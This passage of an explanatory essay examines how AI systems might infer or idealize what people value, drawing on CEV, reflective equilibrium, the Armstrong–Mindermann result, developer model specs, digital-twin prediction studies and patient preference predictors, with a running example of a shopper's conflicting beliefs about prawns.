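|---|---|---|
| Avowals only | Ana's three beliefs | Ignores her liking for prawns |
| Avowals plus tacit and dispositional attitudes | Also her liking for prawns, and her belief that this packet is farmed | Includes attitudes she may reject |
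| Whatever she would accept on being shown it | That buying them is wrong, or a narrower principle | Depends on who shows her, and how |
| Full closure of what she accepts | That buying them is wrong, along with endless trivia | Treats conclusions as independent convictions |

The second rule seems the best of the four, provided the description records which attitudes Ana endorses and which of her beliefs rest on others. It leaves out the conclusion about prawns but includes everything an improved Ana would need to reach or resist it.

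### Seeing every consequence

Suppose the assistant starts from that description and makes Ana logically omniscient. Write $g$ for her principle as it applies to prawns, $(f \wedge s) \rightarrow w$. As before, $f$ means that prawns can feel, $s$ that buying farmed prawns pays for their suffering, and $w$ that it is wrong to buy them. Suppose also that her Friday orders reflect a real belief that there is nothing wrong with buying them, $\neg w$. She would see four valid arguments at once:

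$$g, f, s \vdash w \qquad g, f, \neg w \vdash \neg s \qquad g, s, \neg w \vdash \neg f \qquad f, s, \neg w \vdash \neg g$$

Each argument uses three of her beliefs to refute the fourth, and logically the arguments are equally good. Even if she orders prawns only because she likes them, she would know that her premises and her habit conflict, but not which to keep.

To get any further, the procedure needs a rule of revision, and different rules give different answers:

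- If general principles override habits, Ana stops buying prawns.
- If she gives up whichever belief she is least sure of, the result depends on her confidence. Suppose she is 95% sure of each factual premise and 70% sure of her principle. She drops $\neg w$ if she is 60% sure of it, but drops the principle if she is 80% sure of $\neg w$.
- If she changes her way of life as little as possible, she narrows her principle and keeps ordering prawns.

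If Ana knew everything about prawns and farms, she would know whether the factual premises $f$ and $s$ were true. If they were, she would still have to choose between keeping her principle and eating her dinner. Many people who define value by what an improved person would want also agree with David Hume that no one can work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone. Carlsmith points out that, if this is right, no one can work it out from complete information either.

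Coherence doesn't settle which commitments the procedure should start from. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes working out one's ultimate goals as a search for coherence, and gives the example of a goal that both demands and forbids paperclips less than 20 nanometres long. Something has to determine which of the two requirements to drop. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

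CEV does contain a tiebreaker, the phrase "the people we wished we were". It favours Ana's principle if she wishes she were more consistent about animals, but it may favour ordering the prawns if she wishes she were more easygoing. Her wishes about herself would then influence the Friday order more than any amount of added reasoning power.

### Simulated reflection

Another possible rule of revision is *reflective equilibrium*, a method that philosophers associate with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. A person adjusts their general principles and their particular judgments to one another until they fit. In 2021 Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of the process. An imaginary reasoner starts with a set of commitments $C_0$ and repeats two steps:

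1. Choose the theory $T$ that best combines being systematic with accounting for the current commitments.
2. Revise the commitments to a set $C$ that best combines fitting the theory with staying faithful to $C_0$.

The process stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change. We can score the result by

$$Z(C,T) = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C,C_0),$$

where $A$ measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, $S$ how systematic the theory is, and $F$ how faithful the final commitments are to the initial ones. The weights $\alpha$ determine how much each of these matters.

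The reasoner never overlooks a consequence, because the logical relations between the sentences are built into the model. Even so, separate runs from the same starting commitments can reach different endpoints, because the model chooses at random between options that do equally well.

Andreas Freivogel used the model in 2023 to study whether reasoners who start with different commitments would come to agree. In his simulations, reflection increased agreement but did not produce a unique outcome. Reasoners can therefore reach different endpoints even when none of them makes a logical mistake. The simulations use small sets of artificial sentences, so they can't show how often real people would converge.

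If we entered $g$, $f$, $s$ and $\neg w$ as Ana's initial commitments, giving up any one of them would reduce faithfulness by the same amount. Which one she gave up would depend on the weights and on what else we put in the model. For instance, she might keep her principle if it also accounted for her views about hens, pigs and lobsters, since a theory containing it would then explain more of what she thinks.

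### Why idealize at all?

Even if every procedure led to the same improved Ana, we would need a reason to care what this improved Ana wants. That is awkward for *subjectivists*, who hold that things are good for Ana because she wants them. In 2005 David Enoch asked why they should then look to wants that she doesn't have. He compared idealizing her wants to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no error for a new battery to correct.

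Subjectivists usually idealize because what people actually want can be bad for them. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Enoch replies that choosing improved wants because they give better answers suggests that the right answers don't depend on what she wants.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have them clean their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. We can do this without knowing which flavour will win, because the aim is to give them an accurate experience of each one. Information likewise gives us an accurate picture of the objects of our other desires. If the woman wants to marry her sweetheart only because she misunderstands what the marriage would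 be like, then in a sense she doesn't want the marriage as it really is. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know. Enoch continues the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply gives a good reason to tell an improved Ana what prawn farms are like. If she has been picturing clean ponds and the real ones are filthy, her wish for farmed prawns rests on a mistake about what she is buying. The reply gives less support to the other improvements, because it doesn't explain why we should care what Ana would want with more self-control, with tidier preferences or after years of talking to other people. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, makes the related complaint that critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be.

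CEV, as crazy88 presents it, is a way for an AI to find out roughly what people value, not a definition of value. An imperfect method is good enough for that purpose, but Enoch's question still applies, because the AI can only find out what people value if there is already a fact about it. If Ana's principle, her tastes and her wishes about herself already settle what she values, the AI can try to discover it. If they leave the matter open, extrapolation gives her an answer that she didn't have before.

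### Whether Ana has to listen

In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that the judgments of a fully informed self may have no authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, reports that her argument rests partly on the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that full-information accounts can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies by counting personal ideals among a person's motives.

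That is a good reason to include Ana's ideals in the starting description, but it doesn't mean she should trust every improved version of herself. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness, and it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, which makes him wonder whether the process would show him something precious or turn him into a stranger.

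Sobel raised other doubts in 1994, and crazy88 applies them to CEV. The improved person's outlook would change over time, so there would be many advisors, who might disagree. Perhaps some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one can make it impossible to experience another with fresh eyes. For example, nobody could have every one of their possible first kisses. The improved person might try to avoid this problem by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But those memories might feel different from the lives themselves, and the process might drive the person mad. Finally, someone who had known perfection might decide that their ordinary self would be better off dead.

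A model based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament avoids the first three problems. An AI would simulate many versions of Ana who had developed in different ways, and have them vote and bargain. No version would have to live every life, though crazy88 admits that no version could then compare all the lives. Someone would also have to choose the members carefully, because if most of the lives open to Ana would drive her mad, most members picked at random would be mad.

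### Choosing among improved selves

Carlsmith thinks that letting Ana decide which procedure is right for her leads to a dilemma. If we rely on her actual opinions about how to reflect, they may be as confused as her opinions about prawns, and nothing in the procedure can correct them. If we rely on the opinions she would have after being improved, we first need to know how to improve her. Looking for a procedure that she would endorse after going through it doesn't help, because clever enough brainwashing could pass that test too.

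Carlsmith concludes that several idealizations may be equally good and lead to different values. The idealized versions of a person may still agree on a great deal. For instance, hardly any plausible version would want to spend their life eating bricks. Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks they are best seen as advisors, and the actual person has to choose which to follow. That choice partly creates the person's values, so it can't just be a discovery of them.

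Carlsmith admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice could be more than arbitrary. A choice that Ana makes in a hurry on a Friday evening doesn't obviously deserve more respect than what nearly all her improved selves would advise. How far she should defer to them also depends on how settled her views are. If she has no firm view about animals, she has little to lose by following a version of herself who has thought about them for longer, but if she has firm convictions, she could lose something that matters to her.

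The assistant doesn't need a complete theory of such choices to do the shopping. If every plausible improved version of Ana would refuse prawns that had gone off, it can leave them out without asking her. If some versions would give up farmed prawns and others would narrow the principle, the prediction doesn't settle what to order. The assistant could then show Ana her three beliefs, tell her what the different versions would say, and let her decide.

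## AI systems that infer what people want

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and each has had to decide what a model should do about wants that a user never states. Roughly, OpenAI now asks its models to show someone like Ana what follows from her beliefs and leave the decision to her.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, directly shapes the training of its general-access models. Anthropic separates a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and both from background standards that an answer should meet even if nobody mentions them. Suppose Ana asks Claude to order prawns for a dinner with her sister. Her wants and commitments would sort roughly as follows:

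| | In Ana's case | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desire | Prawns in the basket | Explicit |
| Final goal | A pleasant evening with her sister | Usually dispositional |
| Background standard | Prawns that haven't gone off | Usually tacit |
| Consequence of her principles | No farmed prawns | Entailed |

The last row falls outside Anthropic's three categories. Anthropic does use an idealized test elsewhere in the document. It says that whether it is fine for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

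OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone prefers. So OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, have to act on tacit and dispositional wants.

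OpenAI handles entailed commitments differently. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage on users who might change their minds if they thought longer. Someone might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

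This seems the right place to draw the line. Ana loses very little if the assistant wrongly assumes that she wants the freshest packet, but if it drops the prawns because her beliefs count against them, it has decided for her which of her beliefs should give way. The angry email is an easier example, since nearly everyone would want the warning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ana's case is difficult. An assistant that mentioned prawn farms every Friday would be putting pressure on her, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that even attributing a view to her could change what she thinks.

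These documents show what the companies want, which can differ from what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Neither company's rules explain how to infer what Ana wants from what she does. In their 2018 paper *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a person's conduct alone doesn't determine what they want.

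They describe a person's complete behaviour as a policy $\pi$, which gives the action the person would take in every situation. To explain it, we need a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which represents how they turn wants into actions. The explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Many pairs fit equally well. Ana orders prawns every Friday, and any of these would predict that:

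| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To eat prawns | She picks the best option |
| To avoid funding suffering | She follows habit and doesn't think |
| To avoid prawns at all costs | She always picks the worst option |

The last explanation is absurd, but a simple trick produces one like it for any person. Take a pair that fits, and define a new planner $-p$ that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

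$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The new pair reverses everything the person wants and predicts exactly the same behaviour.

We might hope that the sensible explanation is the simplest. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces $x$. Anyone who has $p$ and $R$ can work out $\pi$, so for some constant $c_1$,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

Now let $R_\pi$ give a reward of 1 whenever the person does what they would in fact do, and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair also fits, and it takes little more than $\pi$ itself to write down:

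$$K(g, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

"Ana is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does" is, up to a fixed constant, as simple as any other explanation. The constant could be large in practice, but we have no reason to expect it to make the sensible explanation simpler, since that explanation needs extra detail to separate her values from her lapses.

More observation doesn't help, because $\pi$ already covers everything Ana would say in any conversation. To treat her calm statement about suffering as better evidence than her Friday order, we have to assume that calm statements are the better guide. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. Most people share many such assumptions, for instance that regret is a sign of a mistake, which is why Ana's friends can understand her. But the theorem means that nobody can tell from her behaviour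 alone which parts of it are failures to live up to a commitment.

Engineers went on making assumptions. When they train a model on people's choices between two answers, a common one is that people choose according to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Under this formula, a person picks $A$ about 73% of the time if it is better by one unit. The formula allows for random slips but not for a steady habit that goes against the person's principles, so a system that used it to learn from Ana's orders would infer that she wants prawns. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner from data instead. This worked better than assuming the wrong biases, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later showed that even a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to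 large errors about what they want.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong's own response, in a research agenda he published on LessWrong in 2019, was to look inside a person's mind for the parts that make up their preferences. A *partial preference* is a comparison someone makes in their mental model of a situation, with most of the world left out. Ana pictures dinner with prawns and dinner without, and prefers the first. On another day she pictures an animal in pain and thinks it would be better if the animal were not in pain. *Meta-preferences* are preferences about one's preferences or about how to combine them, such as a wish to be more consistent.

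The agenda was to collect these pieces, extend them to situations she has never pictured, and combine them into a single utility function, with her meta-preferences adjusting how much weight each piece gets. Armstrong thought that human preferences are contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and often undefined, so he wanted an adequate summary and didn't expect a uniquely correct one. He also wanted to stay fairly close to the person as she is now, because her values might drift during a long simulated reflection.

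Like the best of the four input rules for an idealization procedure, this method starts from tacit and dispositional attitudes as well as avowed ones, and gives an entailed commitment no weight of its own. Her principle about suffering would count against eating prawns once the procedure extended it to them, but her liking for prawns would count in favor, and the outcome would depend on weights that the agenda leaves largely open.

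Armstrong later co-founded a company, Aligned AI, and turned to the problem of how a system should extend its learned concepts to new situations. The leading developers trained language models on human judgments and written guidance instead of building explicit utility functions for their users. Those models now infer from context what a particular user wants.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

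In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject the goal that these methods share, arguing that preferences are a poor record of what people value. Ana ranks sardines above prawns because she thinks that some farms are cruel. The word "cruel" both describes a practice and condemns it, and her ranking does neither. Someone who had only the ranking couldn't tell what she would think of a farm that caused no pain.

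They also argue that some values can't be measured on one scale, so a rational person may have no complete ranking of options to discover. Levi made a similar point about people who must choose before resolving a conflict of values. A perfectly consistent Caligula would also meet the requirements of expected utility theory, because it sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and to have everyone affected negotiate those standards. A good accountant, for example, follows the client's wishes within limits the client didn't set. The developers' documents have moved some way towards role-based standards. OpenAI's revised Spec, for instance, tells models to follow relevant social and professional norms. But OpenAI writes the Spec itself, which falls well short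 of negotiating it with everyone affected.

The proposal mainly changes what preferences are used for, and an assistant still needs to know them. If its role is to shop for Ana according to her values, it has to find out what they are. Role standards can specify when it should ask, when it should guess and what it should refuse, but not whether Ana cares more about prawns or about keeping her promises.

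### Simulating a particular person

Trott's *Alignment* proposes giving a very capable language model the goal of doing what a named person would have wanted after careful thought. One reader objected that a model trained to continue internet text will produce whatever usually follows such a prompt, which may well be fiction. This objection applies less directly to today's assistants, which have had a lot of further training. But the proposal still works only if a model can predict what a particular person would want, and researchers have now tested this kind of prediction on several thousand people.

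The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) different parts of each participant's material and asked it to answer as that person would.

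| What the model knew | Same answer on a social survey | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The person, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

People change some of their answers after two weeks, so the last row is a fairer target than 100%. The best simulation reaches about 92% of that target. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer matches 59.3% of responses, which is 75% of the target.

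The simulations took some answers directly from the interviews and inferred others. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. People believe this kind of thing tacitly, and the model can infer it about as easily as they can. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relied mostly on what people tend to say.

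Knowing more about people did not help predict what they did with money in the games, where no simulation predicted better than guessing that everyone would behave like the average participant. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values turn into choices when something is at stake. That is a serious gap for an assistant trying to reconcile Ana's principles with her Friday order.

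### How much of the person gets through

Other studies call a model of one particular person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted answers the researchers had held back with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

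Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and 1,784 took part in total. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict who will score higher than whom on a given question.

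| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy beyond the 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, but it stayed low.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how twins can look accurate and still miss the person. They split person $i$'s answer to question $j$ into four parts:

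$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average answer to the question, $a_i$ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, $b_{ij}$ is their particular attitude to this question, and $e_{ij}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Someone who likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less has a high $b$ for one and a low $b$ for the other. In the Twin-2K-500 data, where people answered some questions twice, the differences between individuals divided up as follows:

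- 54.8% came from particular attitudes ($b$);
- 6.4% came from general tendencies ($a$);
- 38.8% was noise ($e$).

The twins recovered only about a tenth of $b$, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. Newer models and different prompts made little difference. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on people's answers, reduced its recovery of $b$ in both cases tested. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), which had models estimate personality from people's writing, similarly found that predictions with low average error often stay close to what the model would guess about anyone.

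These results matter for Ana's assistant because her attitude to prawns belongs in $b$, but they don't show that prediction is hopeless. Park and colleagues' best simulation matched the actual person 73% of the time and matched a simulation given no information about the person only 64% of the time, so it had captured something specific to that person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found.

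The most likely explanation is how closely the new questions resembled the information the model already had. The German twins answered questions from the same survey that supplied their information, while Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within one dataset, where the twins did far better on whether people supported particular policies than on most other questions. An assistant that has read years of Ana's messages about food may therefore predict her dinner quite well but still be poor at predicting how she would weigh a promise to her sister.

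All these studies score a twin by whether it gives the answer the person gave, so a perfect twin of Ana would overlook what follows from her three beliefs, just as she does. Existing twins may instead draw inferences that the person misses, since Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues found that simulated people behave more rationally than real ones. A twin might put the three beliefs together and refuse the prawns, and an assistant that took this as a prediction of her answer would mistake one of Ana's commitments for one of her beliefs.

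### Patients who can't be asked

Unlike Ana, who can correct her assistant, an unconscious patient can't correct a wrong guess about what they want. If such a patient has left no clear instructions, doctors in many countries ask a relative to decide as the patient would have, a standard called *substituted judgment*. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies, mostly using hypothetical cases, and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make them more accurate.

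Annette Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other personal records.

Suppose Rosa has told her daughter that she never wants machines to keep her alive. She has also often said that life is worth living as long as she can recognize her grandchildren. After a stroke, she can't communicate and needs a ventilator for about two weeks. Her doctors expect her to recognize her family again.

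If someone had asked Rosa last month whether she would want a ventilator, she would probably have said no, and a good predictor would report that. Working out what her values imply is a different task. Her remark about machines counts against the ventilator, but her remark about her grandchildren, together with the prognosis, counts in favour of it. She may have meant permanent dependence by "machines". A predictor that reported an 80% chance of refusal would hide this conflict, which her daughter may be able to resolve.

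Whoever derives the answer may favour the remark they agree with, as observers did in the true-self experiments. We also can't keep the two tasks entirely apart, because we have to decide what the simulated Rosa knows when we ask her. If we first explain the prognosis and point out the tension between her two remarks, we are running an idealization procedure and no longer predicting what she would have said last month.

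Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of evidence. If 80% of women like Rosa would refuse, that is evidence about the group, and courts are reluctant to convict anyone on such evidence alone. But nobody is accusing Rosa of anything, and a relative's guess also draws on generalizations about people. The personalized predictor partly answers Sharadin's objection, since it would use Rosa's own words. Research on digital twins weakens that answer. A model given all of Rosa's letters may still mostly predict what the average patient wants, and its predictions would carry more authority because they seem to represent her own wishes. Before using such a model, a hospital should check that it is more accurate than the average answer, especially for patients with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

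A related objection is that respecting someone's autonomy means relying on reasons they would use themselves. Being a 74-year-old woman might help predict whether Rosa would refuse a ventilator, but it would not be her reason for refusing. In 2022 E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler reviewed objections of this kind and concluded that they give no reason to reject a predictor. That seems right as long as the prediction is used only as evidence of what Rosa wants. Her daughter might also guess Rosa's wishes from something that was not one of Rosa's reasons, such as the way she once fell silent in a hospital corridor.

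Jakob Mainz raised a harder problem in 2023: some patients may not want an algorithm to infer their preferences. People could be asked about this while they can still answer, but most will never have said. Using the predictor to guess whether Rosa would have accepted its use would itself mean inferring her preferences, which she may have objected to.

Finally, some people would rather have their family decide, even if the family gets it wrong. Defenders reply that a predictor could advise relatives without replacing them, and might ease their burden. Wendler and Rid found in a 2011 review that at least a third of people who make such decisions for others suffer emotionally as a result. The prediction would be most useful to Rosa's daughter if it came with the two conflicting remarks. She would still have to choose between them, because OpenAI's rule of leaving the decision to the person concerned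 doesn't work when that person is unable to make it.
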